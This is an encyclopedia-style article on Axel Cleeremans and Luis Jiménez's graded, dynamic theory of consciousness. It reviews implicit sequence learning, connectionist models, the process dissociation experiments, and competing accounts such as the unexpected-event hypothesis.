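# Axel Cleeremans's Graded, Dynamic View of Conscious and Unconscious Processing

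## Implicit learning and the problem of unconscious knowledge

The graded, dynamic view of consciousness is a theory in cognitive psychology about how conscious and unconscious mental processes are related. Axel Cleeremans, who heads a research group on consciousness at the Université libre de Bruxelles, developed it with Luis Jiménez, then a psychologist at the University of Santiago de Compostela in Spain. In *Implicit learning and consciousness*, a chapter published in 2002, Cleeremans and Jiménez (2001) proposed that a single set of learning mechanisms produces both kinds of processing, and that a mental content becomes available to awareness by degrees.

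The proposal grew out of a dispute over implicit learning, which happens without the intention to learn and yields knowledge the learner finds hard to report. For example, most people can tell a grammatical sentence of their native language from an ungrammatical one without being able to state the rule. Psychologists study implicit learning in the laboratory with arbitrary material, so that prior knowledge helps little.

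### The serial reaction time task

Mary Jo Nissen and Peter Bullemer introduced one of the standard experiments in 1987. An asterisk appears above one of four places in a row on a computer screen, and the participant presses the matching key as fast as possible before the next asterisk appears. Nobody tells the participants that the positions follow a repeating series of ten. If the places are A to D, the series is D-B-C-A-C-B-D-C-B-A. Anticipating the next position takes some memory for context, because D follows A-C-B, while A follows D-C-B.

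Reaction times fall with practice, but this could simply be because people get faster at pressing keys. When the experimenter replaces the series with random positions, reaction times rise again, as Frensch and Miner (1994) recount, so the participants must have learned something about the order. Nissen and Bullemer also tested this knowledge directly, for instance by asking participants to predict the next position from the preceding ones, and found that participants had not necessarily been aware of the series. Patients with Korsakoff's syndrome, a severe form of amnesia, also learned the series.

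Psychologists call it a dissociation when performance shows knowledge that a test of awareness does not. What the participants lack depends on the meaning of awareness. The philosopher Ned Block distinguishes phenomenal consciousness, the subjective experience of what it is like to be in a state, from access consciousness, the availability of a content for reasoning, report and the control of action. Participants at the keyboard experience every asterisk they see, but they seem to lack access to the regularity. Cleeremans and Jiménez also ask whether behaviour can change without a matching change in experience, which a questionnaire can test only indirectly. They treat the two kinds of consciousness as closely related and leave open how far one can occur without the other.

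### From a dissociation to two systems

Arthur Reber, whose experiments in the 1960s began the modern study of implicit learning, took results like these as evidence for a separate unconscious learning system. Cleeremans (1997), in *Principles for Implicit Learning*, examined the assumptions behind that inference. Spelled out for the key-pressing task, they are roughly these:

1. The change in reaction times shows that the person knows something about the sequence.
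2. The awareness test asks about that same knowledge, and detects all of it that is conscious.
3. Each of the two tasks engages only one mental process.
4. When performance on two tasks comes apart, separate parts of the mind produce it.

Reber also argued from evolution that, because reflective consciousness arrived late, an older, unconscious way of learning must have come before it and should survive in humans. Dienes and Berry (1997) objected in *Implicit learning* that evolution could just as well have made the products of the old system conscious in our species.

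Most critics criticised the awareness test. David Shanks and Mark St. John argued that it must tap the knowledge that drives performance and pick up all the relevant conscious knowledge. Cleeremans, Destrebecqz and Boyer (1998), in *Implicit learning*, call these conditions the information criterion and the sensitivity criterion. In Reber's task, participants memorised letter strings that followed hidden rules, then sorted new strings into grammatical and ungrammatical. They got about 69% right, where guessing gives 50%, but could not state the rules. They may have sorted by familiar fragments, in which case asking about rules tests for knowledge they never had. When Dulany and colleagues had people mark the letters that made a string grammatical or ungrammatical, the marks accounted for their sorting very well.

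In reply, Dienes and Berry suggest that knowledge also counts as unconscious when people believe they are guessing but perform above chance, or when their confidence is unrelated to their accuracy. These criteria are closer to the everyday meaning of "unconscious", though Dienes and Berry judged that the evidence was not yet convincing. It may be impossible for any test to meet Shanks and St. John's demand, because a test sensitive enough to detect all conscious knowledge will probably detect some unconscious knowledge as well.

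Cleeremans puts more emphasis on the last assumption in the list, that separate performances imply separate parts. This assumption is usually supported by a double dissociation, in which one factor affects task X but not task Y, and another affects Y but not X. Dianne Berry and Donald Broadbent found one using a simulated sugar factory. Practice improved people's control of the factory's output but not their answers to questions about it, while detailed instructions improved their answers but not their control.

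Research on reading shows how a double dissociation can arise without two separate systems. One brain-damaged patient read aloud 67% of concrete words such as "table" but only 13% of abstract words such as "truth". Another read 36% of concrete words and 55% of abstract ones. David Plaut and Tim Shallice reproduced both profiles in a single computer model that had learned to pronounce 40 words. In the model, concrete words had about four times as many features of meaning as abstract words. Cutting connections between spelling and meaning did more harm to the abstract words. Heavy damage to the connections that let related features of meaning support one another did more harm to the concrete words, even though every word used both sets of connections. A double dissociation between implicit and explicit learning therefore can't rule out a single shared system, though the model doesn't show that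 they share one.

### Knowledge in weights

Plaut and Shallice's model is a connectionist network, and Cleeremans and Jiménez base their own view on how such networks hold knowledge. A network consists of many simple units joined by connections. Each unit has an activation, a number for how active it is, and each connection has a weight, a number for how strongly one unit raises or lowers another's activation. To get a unit's new activation, the program multiplies the activation of each unit that feeds it by the weight of the connection, adds up the results and usually converts the total to a value within a fixed range. Activations change from moment to moment, while weights last and are changed slightly by learning.

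Suppose a network of this kind has learned the key-pressing sequence. After D, C and B, activation flowing through the altered weights makes the unit for A more active, so the response to A is ready sooner. This happens even though the network contains no sentence stating that A comes next.

Cleeremans cites an example from Jeffrey Elman, who trained a network to predict the next letter in a long stream. Elman made the stream by putting b, d and g in random order and then expanding them to "ba", "dii" and "guuu". After training, the network made large errors on the consonants, which were unpredictable, and small errors on the vowels. If a person showed the same pattern of errors, a psychologist would probably infer that they had stored three chunks, but the network has no stored chunks to retrieve.

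Cleeremans and Jiménez reserve the word "representation" for a temporary pattern of activation over a network's units, which excludes knowledge stored in the connection weights. An outside observer can describe a weight as standing for a regularity, but the system itself cannot inspect the weight and can only run activation through it.

### Commander Data and the Zombie

Cleeremans and Jiménez blame the continuing dispute over whether there is a second, unconscious mind on an older view of thought, in which all cognition is symbol manipulation. On this view, a processor fetches a stored expression, such as "if the last three positions were D, C and B, expect A", and acts on it. Because the expression exists apart from the processor and has separable parts, the processor could also fetch it for another purpose, such as reporting it to the experimenter. Cleeremans points to a model by Ling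 and Marinov that learned a similar task as a set of if-then rules; adding a routine to justify each response by citing its rule would be trivial. On this view, a symbol that guides behaviour already has everything it needs for report, and nothing about its form could make it unconscious. Unconscious thought can then only be conscious thought minus the consciousness, a formula Cleeremans and Jiménez take from the philosopher John Searle.

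This pushes theorists towards one of two extremes. They can deny that unconscious cognition exists, which makes the mind resemble Commander Data, the android in *Star Trek* who can report how much force he is putting on a steel door and how many circuits in his brain are active. Or they can accept unconscious cognition, but then they need a hidden system as capable as the conscious one. This system is the Zombie, named after the imaginary beings in David Chalmers's philosophy that process information exactly as people do but experience nothing. Cleeremans and Jiménez argue that consciousness has no function on either view, because it merely accompanies cognition without changing it if all cognition is conscious, and adds nothing if the Zombie can do everything without it.

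Cleeremans is right that hidden knowledge fits awkwardly with the symbolic view, but the view doesn't rule it out. Programs routinely run compiled code that they cannot print out as rules, and Cleeremans dismisses the corresponding idea in psychology, knowledge compilation, with very little argument. His two figures also differ in more than degree. Data is defined by access to his own states, and a philosophical zombie by its lack of experience. A zombie would give the same reports as its conscious twin. The participants at the keyboard are like neither figure. The objection that consciousness would have no function is also weaker against the extreme where all cognition is conscious, since consciousness might be present throughout cognition because cognition depends on it.

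Cleeremans and Jiménez call the two positions caricatures, and Cleeremans concedes that no one really takes the idea of a complete shadow mind literally. Shanks and St. John, who concluded that awareness almost always accompanies human learning, come closest to the Data position. Cleeremans and Jiménez also group two other theories with it, but these are harder to place.

### Perruchet and Vinter: all mental life is conscious

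Pierre Perruchet and Annie Vinter, psychologists at the Université de Bourgogne, hold that the only mental representations are those in a person's present experience. Everything else, in their view, is unconscious neural processing, which produces representations without containing any. In their theory, called self-organizing consciousness, simple associative mechanisms work on whatever is conscious at the moment and so change what the person will be conscious of next.

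Perruchet and Vinter support their view with a computer model of how people find words in an unbroken stream of artificial speech such as "bupadapatubi". Attention picks out short fragments. Fragments that belong to a word recur and grow stronger, while those that straddle two words recur less often and fade. The model ends up with the words, and it never computes anything that a listener could not have in mind. Perruchet and Vinter consider this account more economical than one in which the unconscious calculates statistics. The model also makes use of limited attention and quick forgetting, which are only obstacles in many theories.

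Conditioning is another example. A person who has encountered a neutral stimulus paired with an unpleasant one may later avoid the neutral stimulus, even after forgetting the pairing. Many psychologists would say the person unconsciously infers that the unpleasant stimulus is coming. Perruchet and Vinter answer that no inference is necessary, because the once neutral stimulus has itself come to seem unpleasant.

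That person cannot explain the avoidance by introspection, as Commander Data could, so the label fits Perruchet and Vinter badly. The complaint that consciousness does nothing fits them even less. Cleeremans and Jiménez adopt Perruchet and Vinter's idea that learning shapes conscious experience, but reject the claim that this is all learning does. Learning about cats also slightly changes how a person will process dogs, because the two share units and weights, and the person may not notice the change.

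Perruchet and Vinter could call the side effect neural and keep their theory. A weak pattern of activation that evokes other representations while staying outside awareness would be a bigger problem for their theory, because they define a representation partly by its ability to evoke others. They doubt that experiments have reliably shown such a pattern, so this part of the disagreement is about evidence as well as terminology.

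### Dienes and Perner: explicit in some respects

Zoltan Dienes and Josef Perner argue that knowledge can be explicit in one respect and implicit in another, depending on what is represented. When someone sees a cat, their mental state represents the property of being a cat explicitly, because a lion would cause a different state. But it may leave implicit that this particular animal has that property. A fuller representation would include that fact, and a still fuller one would also include that the person knows it. A participant who picks the right key and sincerely calls it a guess has the content but does not represent it as knowledge.

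Jiménez and Cleeremans (1999) objected that Dienes and Perner's theory makes implicit knowledge inert. It attributes any effect on behaviour to a representation just explicit enough to produce it, so the explicit part seems to produce every effect. In *Deconstructing RTK*, Perner and Dienes (1999) replied that less explicit knowledge does have effects, but fewer, because it makes fewer internal distinctions. They argued that the particular cat also matters, because it caused the state, and smiling and saying "cat" would be out of place without it. They added that even a committed connectionist could accept their assumptions, which counts against tracing their theory to the symbolic picture.

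Perner and Dienes do not belong with Commander Data either, because on their account people can use knowledge without knowing that they have it. Cleeremans and Jiménez partly concede this when they say that the theory ends up near that extreme inadvertently, and later in the chapter they use the theory to explain how a strong representation can remain implicit. But their objection has some merit. Perner and Dienes place the causal role of the implicit part in the surroundings and that of the explicit part in the mind's internal distinctions, so what a representation leaves out still makes no difference inside the head. Cleeremans and Jiménez want something inside the head that is implicit and has effects of its own. They propose a poor-quality pattern of activation, meaning one that is weak, unstable or hard to tell apart from others, which can help push a finger towards the right key without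 the person noticing it or being able to hold it back.

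## How quality of representation is meant to determine awareness

Cleeremans and Jiménez use "quality of representation" to mean the strength, stability in time and distinctiveness of an activation pattern, all of which come in degrees. As quality increases, the pattern affects behaviour more and, up to a point, becomes more available to awareness.

### Strength, stability and distinctiveness

A pattern's strength depends on how many units take part in it and how active they are. Its stability is how long the network can keep it active during processing. It is more distinctive when it shares fewer units with the patterns for similar things.

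Strength, stability and distinctiveness can each vary alone, as an invented example shows. Suppose that in the key-pressing task, units 1, 2 and 3 together represent "A comes next", each with an activation of 0.8 out of 1. Lowering the activations to 0.2 makes the pattern weaker. Keeping them at 0.8 but letting them fade after a twentieth of a second, instead of two seconds, makes it less stable. Distinctiveness can change while the pattern itself stays the same. If "B comes next" uses units 4, 5 and 6, the two patterns share no units. If it uses units 2, 3 and 4, they share two of their three units and are hard for the rest of the system to distinguish.

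Some brain areas probably specialise in some of these properties. The prefrontal cortex supports working memory, which requires patterns that last. The hippocampus seems to use more distinctive patterns than the cortex, because its patterns become active only for particular combinations of features. Cleeremans (2014), in *Connecting Conscious and Unconscious Processing*, compares remembering that Brutus the dog bit you yesterday with knowing that all dogs are mammals. The memory of the bite is more distinctive, and in a sense more explicit, because it belongs to a single event.

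Quality comes mainly from learning. Cleeremans and Jiménez assume that all processing changes the connection weights a little, whether or not the person intends to learn. In Hebbian learning, for instance, a connection grows stronger whenever the units it links are active together. Other changes depend on a goal because they correct the weights when the output misses a target. Over many repetitions, both kinds of change produce patterns that are stronger and easier to tell apart.

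### How weak patterns affect behaviour

In a network, each group of units passes activation on continuously, without waiting for the previous group to finish. Cleeremans and Jiménez take this idea from the psychologist James McClelland. Even a weak pattern therefore has some effect, as long as other sources of activation push in the same direction.

Suppose that pressing key A requires an activation of 1, and that an asterisk above A adds 0.1 every 50 milliseconds. The response then takes 500 milliseconds. If a weak expectation of A has already added 0.1, the response takes only 450. Without the asterisk, the same expectation is far too weak to trigger the response. A strong pattern could trigger it on its own, an ability that Cleeremans and Jiménez call generative capacity.

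Cleeremans and Jiménez describe knowledge in the connection weights, which the system cannot inspect, as "in the system" but not "for the system", a phrase they borrow from Andy Clark and Annette Karmiloff-Smith. Cleeremans (2008), in *Consciousness*, gives the example of a network that Geoffrey Hinton trained on the family trees of an English and an Italian family. Given "Maria" and "wife", the network had to output "Roberto". Each person had a separate input unit, so nothing in the input marked Maria as Italian. After training, some of the units between input and output responded to nationality anyway, but the network could use this sensitivity only for its one task.

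Hinton's example shows that distinguishing weights from activations is not enough. The response to nationality is an activation, so it counts as a representation by the 2002 definition, but like knowledge in the weights, it is only "in the system". Cleeremans later accepted that even stable patterns can be only "in the system", which is one reason he added a requirement that the system represent its own representations.

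### The three curves

Cleeremans and Jiménez summarise their view in a figure with three curves plotted against quality of representation. One curve shows potency, the degree to which a representation can influence behaviour. Potency rises with quality but is never quite zero, because even poor representations have some influence.

The curve for control, the ability to modulate or inhibit a representation's influence, peaks at intermediate quality. People cannot control a weak representation because they cannot tell it apart from others, and they cannot control a very strong one because it dominates processing.

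The last curve, for availability to subjective experience, combines the other two. Cleeremans and Jiménez write that they obtained it by "convolving" them, but they give no equation. In mathematics, convolution slides one curve along another and adds up the products at each step, so each result depends on values from many places along the axis. That would be an odd way to calculate how available a single representation is, and they may have used the word loosely. In 2008 Cleeremans wrote that he had added the two curves.

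The table below tries both multiplication and addition. The numbers are invented, and neither calculation is the authors' own formula.

| Region | Potency | Control | Product | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.20 |
| Explicit | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 1.40 |
| Automatic | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 1.15 |

Experience peaks at intermediate quality whether the two values are multiplied or added. The availability of automatic representations is 42% of the peak with multiplication and 82% with addition, so a well-practised skill should be faint in experience under the first rule and almost as vivid as a new one under the second. The position of the peak also depends on how steeply control declines. If control fell only to 0.6 in the automatic region, the product would be 0.57 and the sum 1.55, and experience would be greatest there under both rules.

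Cleeremans and Jiménez also equate potency with availability to access consciousness, which is hard to accept. An expectation that speeds up a key press by 50 milliseconds has some potency, but it isn't accessible in Block's sense, because the person can't reason with it or report it.

### Learning the piano

The figure has three regions, which Cleeremans and Jiménez call implicit, explicit and automatic, and they use piano playing as an example of a skill that passes through them. The figure applies separately to each of the many modules, or groups of units, that a task involves. A beginner can therefore be well aware of the effort of planning every movement while still being at the implicit stage for whole phrases. The beginner already has a good representation of each single key, but the representation of a phrase is still weak and can only nudge a finger towards the next note when the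 score and the preceding notes help.

With practice, the phrase becomes a strong and distinct pattern. The player can now start it at will, slow it down, hold it back or describe it, so it has become explicit. After much more practice it becomes automatic, and the whole sequence is difficult to stop once started. By then the player may be thinking about a longer passage. Cleeremans and Jiménez suggest that experience mostly reflects the most abstract representation active at the time, while the simpler ones beneath it still contribute. The automatic movements remain, but experts regain flexibility by learning new ways to inhibit or adjust them.

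The same axis applies within a single trial. The pattern a stimulus produces starts out weak and takes time to build up, and a new stimulus may interrupt it before it becomes explicit. In *Time, action, and consciousness* (2007), Cleeremans and Jean-Christophe Sarrazin argue from studies of implicit learning, memory and conditioning that having more time to process material during learning also helps people report and control their knowledge.

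Representations can also change over the longer time scale of child development. Yuko Munakata and colleagues trained a network to anticipate the return of an object that had passed behind a screen. Its representation of the hidden object grew stronger with training, but the network never acquired a rule that hidden objects still exist. Differences in strength could also explain why infants seem to know about a hidden object when researchers measure where they look, but not when they measure whether they reach for it. Cleeremans and Jiménez call their view "dynamic" because a representation can move along the axis over milliseconds, months of practice or years of childhood.

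### Four ways for knowledge to be implicit

The framework allows knowledge to be implicit for four different reasons:

1. It exists only in the connection weights, and shows itself only through the patterns that the weights help to produce.
2. It is an activation pattern, but one too weak, too brief or too similar to others to reach awareness.
3. It is a good pattern that the person has not connected with the situation. Someone may notice a finger moving to the right key without realising that a learned sequence is the cause.
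4. It is so strong that it guides behaviour without any need for intention or monitoring. Cleeremans and Jiménez doubt that this knowledge is truly unconscious, because people can become aware of it by paying attention.

Cleeremans considers a high-quality representation necessary for awareness, but not sufficient. He supports this with cases in which people fail to see things that should produce strong representations. Some patients with damage to the visual cortex respond correctly to objects they say they can't see, a condition known as blindsight. Healthy people can miss an object in plain view when they are attending to something else. He concludes that even a strong representation may need attention to become conscious.

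These cases are weaker evidence than they seem, because a clearly visible object does not necessarily produce a strong and stable pattern in the brain of someone who is ignoring it. Cleeremans suggests that the mechanisms other theories propose, such as attention amplifying a signal, all make representations strong, stable and distinctive. If so, the people who missed the object may have had a poor representation of it, and high quality could still be sufficient for awareness.

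### What awareness is for

Cleeremans and Jiménez hold that the function of consciousness is flexible, adaptive control over behaviour, and they support this by asking when control is needed. Weak representations influence behaviour too little to do much harm. Automatic ones influence it strongly, but long practice should already have made them suitable. Control is most useful for representations between these two, which are strong enough to produce an action but which experience has not yet refined. They expect awareness to be greatest for these representations too.

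The argument assumes that practice produces good habits. Cleeremans and Jiménez allow for exceptions such as addiction and the Stroop task, in which the habit of reading makes it harder to name the ink colour of a word like "red" printed in blue. A pianist who has repeatedly practised a wrong note is another exception, and such bad habits are common.

More seriously, the argument explains why control is useful but not why it should involve experience. Cleeremans and Jiménez answer that an agent has no reason to avoid danger unless danger feels bad. But an animal that avoided danger without feeling anything would still be more likely to survive, so they need a further reason to think feeling is essential.

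### Three objections

Automatic representations have the highest quality, yet people are less aware of them than of representations in the middle of the range. This seems to contradict the claim that awareness increases with quality. Cleeremans and Jiménez can reply that automatic representations remain available but are usually outside the focus of awareness. For example, people rarely notice how they walk, but they do as soon as they stumble. The reply is plausible, but it doesn't match the figure, where availability itself declines at the high end. The figure would be better with one curve for what people usually experience and another for what they could experience if they paid attention.

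Cleeremans and Jiménez also don't provide a rule for combining the three properties into a single axis. It is unclear, for example, whether a strong pattern that lasts a twentieth of a second has higher quality than a weak one that lasts two seconds. The properties may also conflict. Some networks settle into one of several stable patterns, and the range of inputs that leads to a given pattern is its basin of attraction. Cleeremans and Jiménez expect these basins to become wider and more distinctive as knowledge becomes explicit, but Cleeremans later linked distinctiveness to narrow basins, since a pattern with a wide basin responds to many different inputs.

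The best reply is to claim only that, below the automatic region, improving one of the properties while the other two stay the same should make a representation more available. Researchers could test this claim without a formula, but it would not tell them whether the strong, brief pattern is more available than the weak, lasting one.

The claim that quality determines awareness risks being circular. If psychologists judged the quality of a representation by whether people can report it, the claim could never be false. The link between quality and potency has a similar problem. It was an assumption in 2002, but by 2008 Cleeremans had written that high-quality representations are more potent "by definition".

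Researchers can avoid circular reasoning by measuring quality independently of awareness. In a computer model, they can measure it from the activations. With people, they can vary practice or processing time, or record brain activity. Cleeremans, Mudrik and Seth (2025), in *Consciousness science*, list the stability of neural activity among the possible signatures of consciousness. They also warn that conscious processing often comes with stronger signals and better performance, so a strong signal may accompany awareness without producing it.

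*What triggers explicit awareness in implicit sequence learning?* (Esser, Lustig and Haider, 2021) describes an experiment designed to hold strength constant. Two groups received the same number of regular and random trials, but one group received them in short blocks and the other in a random mixture. The group with blocks acquired more explicit knowledge. Esser and colleagues think these participants noticed that the task had suddenly become easier or harder and began to look for a reason.

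However, equal numbers of trials do not guarantee equally strong representations, because the mixture broke up the longer runs from which people could learn the sequence. A defender of the graded view could also say that the blocks made the sequence more distinctive or drew attention to it. But without separate measurements of strength, distinctiveness and attention, a defender could use such replies to explain away almost any result.

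### What comes in degrees

In *Consciousness as a graded and an all-or-none phenomenon*, Windey and Cleeremans (2015) argue that anyone who calls consciousness graded should specify which aspect they mean. The 2002 framework is mainly about how available a particular content is. Availability can vary by degrees, since a person may recall part of a sequence easily, only with effort, or not at all.

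Even if quality of representation comes in degrees, experience itself may not. Quality might rise smoothly while experience begins abruptly, just as water cools gradually but freezes at a particular temperature, a comparison Cleeremans uses for graded processing in general. All-or-none steps could also add up to an almost smooth change in experience. Windey and Cleeremans imagine a picture made of pixels, each of which a viewer either sees or doesn't, so that the viewer could see more and more of the picture almost smoothly. The experience of something faint also need not be a faint experience, because a person can see a pale grey patch perfectly clearly.

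A creature's overall level of consciousness is separate from how aware it is of a particular content. A drowsy person may hear an alarm clearly, while someone fully awake may barely see a brief flash. Cleeremans and colleagues report an open debate about whether levels of consciousness are degrees on one scale, positions on several dimensions or distinct global states. The 2002 framework can't settle this, because it concerns individual representations. Even if awareness of a content is graded, it doesn't follow that one animal is more conscious than another.

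Philosophers also disagree about whether experience can have borderline cases. Just as some people are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, a brain that changes gradually might pass through states that are neither clearly conscious nor clearly unconscious. Opponents argue that any experience, however dim, is still an experience. Windey and Cleeremans lean this way when they remark that something "a little bit there" is, fundamentally, there. Supporters of borderline cases can answer that imagination is a poor guide because anyone who imagines what a borderline state is like is already imagining a definite experience. The 2002 framework is compatible with both positions, since a smooth scale of quality could have either a sharp or a blurred boundary between no experience and some.

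## Experiments on whether awareness is gradual or all-or-none

If awareness depends on the quality of a representation, people who have less time to build one should acquire knowledge that affects their behavior but that they cannot control. Arnaud Destrebecqz and Cleeremans tested this in 2001 with the key-pressing task. They used a method from memory research in which conscious and unconscious knowledge have opposite effects, because unconscious knowledge can also raise scores on an ordinary awareness test.

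### The process dissociation procedure

The psychologist Larry Jacoby introduced the process dissociation procedure in 1991. Suppose someone has studied a list of words that includes "table" and then has to complete "tab__". Under inclusion instructions, the person has to use a word from the list or, failing that, the first word that comes to mind. Under exclusion instructions, the person has to use a word that was not on the list. A conscious memory of "table" helps the person follow both instructions. An unconscious influence makes "table" come to mind in both cases, which leads to mistakes under exclusion instructions.

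Jacoby expressed this in two equations, where C is the probability of consciously remembering the word and A is the probability that it comes to mind automatically:

- Inclusion score = C + A(1 − C)
- Exclusion score = A(1 − C)

Subtracting the exclusion score from the inclusion score gives C, the estimate of conscious influence. The equations assume that conscious and unconscious influences are independent, which many researchers dispute. Destrebecqz and Cleeremans avoided this assumption by comparing the two scores directly.

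### Learning with and without a pause

Destrebecqz and Cleeremans trained two groups of 12 students on a repeating series of 12 positions, in which each position depended on the previous two. The next stimulus appeared 250 milliseconds after each key press in one group and immediately in the other. After 12 blocks of 96 trials, a different sequence replaced the first for one block. Reaction times rose by 100 milliseconds in the group with the pause and by 68 in the group without it. Both groups had therefore learned something about the sequence, and the difference between them was not statistically significant.

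Destrebecqz and Cleeremans then told the participants about the pattern and asked them to generate 96 key presses that resembled it, followed by 96 that avoided it. They counted how many of the 94 overlapping three-position runs (triplets) came from the training sequence. Participants could not press the same key twice in a row, so about 33% of triplets would match by chance. The exclusion scores below come from the published counts, and the inclusion scores were calculated from the published test statistics.

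| Pause in training | Inclusion | Exclusion | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 milliseconds | 56% | 32% | 24 points |
| None | 43% | 40% | 3 points |

The group with the pause could produce the sequence or avoid it, as instructed. The group without the pause produced it more often than chance even when trying to avoid it. Finally, participants rated 24 triplets, 12 of them old, on a six-point scale from certainly old to certainly new. The ratings for old and new triplets differed by almost a full point in the group with the pause, but by less than a tenth of a point in the group without it.

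Destrebecqz and Cleeremans explained these results by the quality of the memory traces. A pause gives people time to connect each position with the ones before it, which makes the traces stronger. Without a pause, the traces stay weak and depend on support from the context, which in the generation task comes from the participant's own key presses. Someone who trained on 3-4-2 and has just pressed 3 and 4 will be slightly more likely to press 2. To avoid 2, the person would have to recognise it as the trained continuation, and the trace is too weak for that. It is also too weak for the person to tell old triplets from new ones in the recognition test.

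### Power and replication

Curran (2001), in *Implicit learning revealed by the method of opposition*, called this compelling evidence of learning without awareness. But part of that evidence is the lack of a significant difference between inclusion and exclusion in the group without a pause. Such a null result may only mean that the test was too insensitive, or the sample too small, to detect awareness. Assuming equal variability in the two groups, the 95% confidence interval for the three-point difference runs from about −8 to +15 points, so participants without a pause could have had more than half as much control as those in the other group.

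The above-chance exclusion score is better evidence because it is a positive finding. However, people do not press keys at random, so a fairer baseline is how often they produced triplets from the sequence they hadn't trained on. Participants without the pause averaged 37.7 triplets from the sequence they had trained on and 31.6 from the other, a difference that was only just significant in a one-tailed test.

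Two other groups failed to replicate the result, according to *Implicit sequence learning and conscious awareness* (Fu, Fu and Dienes, 2007). Leonora Wilkinson and David Shanks in 2004, and Elisabeth Norman and colleagues in 2006, found that participants trained without a pause produced more of the sequence under inclusion than exclusion instructions, and no more than the baseline under exclusion. These were also null results, but if the effect was as large as in 2001, Wilkinson and Shanks had about an 80% chance of detecting it and Norman's group 75%, so there was only a 5% chance that both would miss it. The true chance that both would miss it was probably higher, because small studies that find an effect tend to overestimate it.

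Fu and colleagues noticed that Wilkinson and Shanks had rewarded good performance on the generation tests, while Destrebecqz and Cleeremans had not. They trained 56 students without a pause and promised half of them extra money before the tests. Both groups showed some control, but only the students who were not promised money produced the training sequence more often than baseline when trying to avoid it. Each earlier result was therefore reproduced under its original reward conditions.

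The students without the reward may have known which triplets to avoid but not made the effort, in which case their knowledge was conscious all along. Or the reward may have made people examine their knowledge more closely and so become aware of it. Fu and colleagues therefore offered everyone a reward in two more experiments. Exclusion scores were still above baseline when only 75% of positions followed the sequence, but not when 87.5% did. With the 87.5% version, they were above baseline after 6 blocks of training but not after 15.

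The effect of training length is good evidence for Cleeremans and Jiménez's view that early traces influence behaviour before people can control them. Theories with separate learning systems are compatible with this effect but don't predict it.

### Does control measure awareness?

The procedure also assumes that people can control what they are aware of. Gaillard, Destrebecqz and Cleeremans (2012) found an exception in *The influence of articulatory suppression on the control of implicit sequence knowledge*. They trained 57 students with a 250-millisecond pause and had one group repeat "ba-ba-ba" during the generation task to block inner speech. This group had more trouble avoiding the training sequence, yet could still recognise fragments of it afterwards. Someone who is aware of the sequence can therefore have a high exclusion score because they fail to control their use of it.

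Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Testing the Process Dissociation Procedure by Behavioral and Neuroimaging Data*, object to the logic of the procedure. They argue that to avoid the correct position, a participant first has to work out what it is, just as in the inclusion task. Their faster-paced group of 23 people scored above chance under exclusion but not under inclusion. This is odd, because knowledge that affects responses against a person's will should also affect them when the person tries to use it. But noise could easily produce this pattern in such a small sample. Huang, Li and colleagues (2017), in *fMRI Investigation on Gradual Change of Awareness States in Implicit Sequence Learning*, found the same pattern at the faster pace and the reverse at a slower one, and took this as a shift from unconscious to conscious knowledge. When they compared the two groups directly, though,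 none of the differences was significant.

### A separate system for explicit memory

Even if some sequence knowledge is unconscious, it may come from a different memory system than conscious knowledge does, rather than from weaker traces in the same system. The best-known evidence for separate systems comes from the patient H.M. After surgeons removed parts of his medial temporal lobes, a region that includes the hippocampus, he could no longer form new conscious memories but could still learn some skills. Paul Reber (2013), in *The neural basis of implicit learning and memory*, argues that such cases are hard to reconcile with the idea that implicit and explicit memory share one set of representations.

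Reber nevertheless agrees with Cleeremans and Jiménez on much. He rejects the idea of a dedicated implicit learning system and attributes implicit learning to plasticity throughout the brain, which gradually adapts each circuit to experience. If a separate implicit system existed, damage to it should be able to remove all implicit learning and spare explicit memory, but no one has observed this. He thinks only explicit memory has a specialised system.

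Cleeremans and Jiménez could reply that the hippocampus contributes unusually distinctive patterns, so damage to it lowers the quality of representations. This would explain why conscious memory suffers most, and would fit the findings Reber mentions in which medial temporal damage impairs some implicit learning. But if the hippocampus performs computations that strengthening representations elsewhere could never replace, conscious and implicit memory differ in more than degree.

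Brain imaging hasn't settled the question. Destrebecqz, Peigneux and colleagues, in *The neural correlates of implicit and explicit sequence learning*, scanned people during the generation task. Activity in the striatum, a structure deep in the brain, accompanied producing the sequence when told not to, and activity in the medial prefrontal cortex accompanied avoiding it. The two areas worked together under exclusion instructions only in people who had trained with a pause. Separate learning systems could produce this result, but so could a single learning process whose products the prefrontal cortex can control only when they are good enough.

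### Noticing a change and looking for its cause

In their unexpected-event hypothesis, Peter Frensch, Hilde Haider and colleagues propose a different route to awareness. As people learn a sequence implicitly, they become faster, find the task easier or even press a key before the stimulus appears. If they notice this and it surprises them, they look for the reason. They may then discover the sequence and form a new representation of it. On this view, the implicit trace itself never becomes conscious.

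Some participants' reaction times drop abruptly during training, and these participants can usually report the sequence afterwards. How people explain their own behaviour also affects whether they gain explicit knowledge. According to Esser and colleagues, when Haider and Frensch gave participants a simpler reason for their premature key presses, such as lapses of attention, the presses no longer led to more explicit knowledge.

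Schwager, Rünger and colleagues (2012), in *Data-driven sequence learning or search*, tested the hypothesis against an account based on growing trace strength. Participants matched colours by pressing one of six keys, and the correct keys could follow a repeating series of six. After 300 training trials, every group had a regular sequence for 180 more. Two groups also had occasional runs of three trials with a shorter pause, meant to make them feel surprisingly fast. Schwager and colleagues then counted how many of the 252 participants could report at least four consecutive positions of the final sequence.

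| First 300 trials | Last 180 trials | Participants | Could report it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Regular | 59 | 20% |
| Random | Regular, altered timing | 37 | 22% |
| Regular | Same sequence | 56 | 30% |
| Regular | Same sequence, altered timing | 56 | 36% |
| Regular | New sequence | 44 | 39% |

People who switched to a new sequence and people who began with random trials both practised the final sequence only 30 times, but almost twice as many of those who switched could report it. If strength alone mattered, they should have done no better. They also did at least as well as people who had practised the same sequence 80 times.

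Some participants had discovered a sequence during the first 300 trials, so Schwager and colleagues also analyzed only those who had not. In the last 180 trials, about 11% of the people who continued with the same sequence discovered it, compared with roughly a quarter of those who switched. The difference narrowly missed significance, even in a one-tailed test.

The results count against the simple claim that awareness follows from practice with a particular sequence, but they are weaker evidence that surprise causes it. Altering the timing was the most direct attempt to surprise people, and it had no reliable effect. People who had practised with random trials discovered the sequence more often in their first 180 regular trials than people who met it at the start of the experiment, but this may be because practice made colour matching easier and left them more attention for patterns. Because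 implicit learning was slight in this task, the experiment provides little evidence about strong traces.

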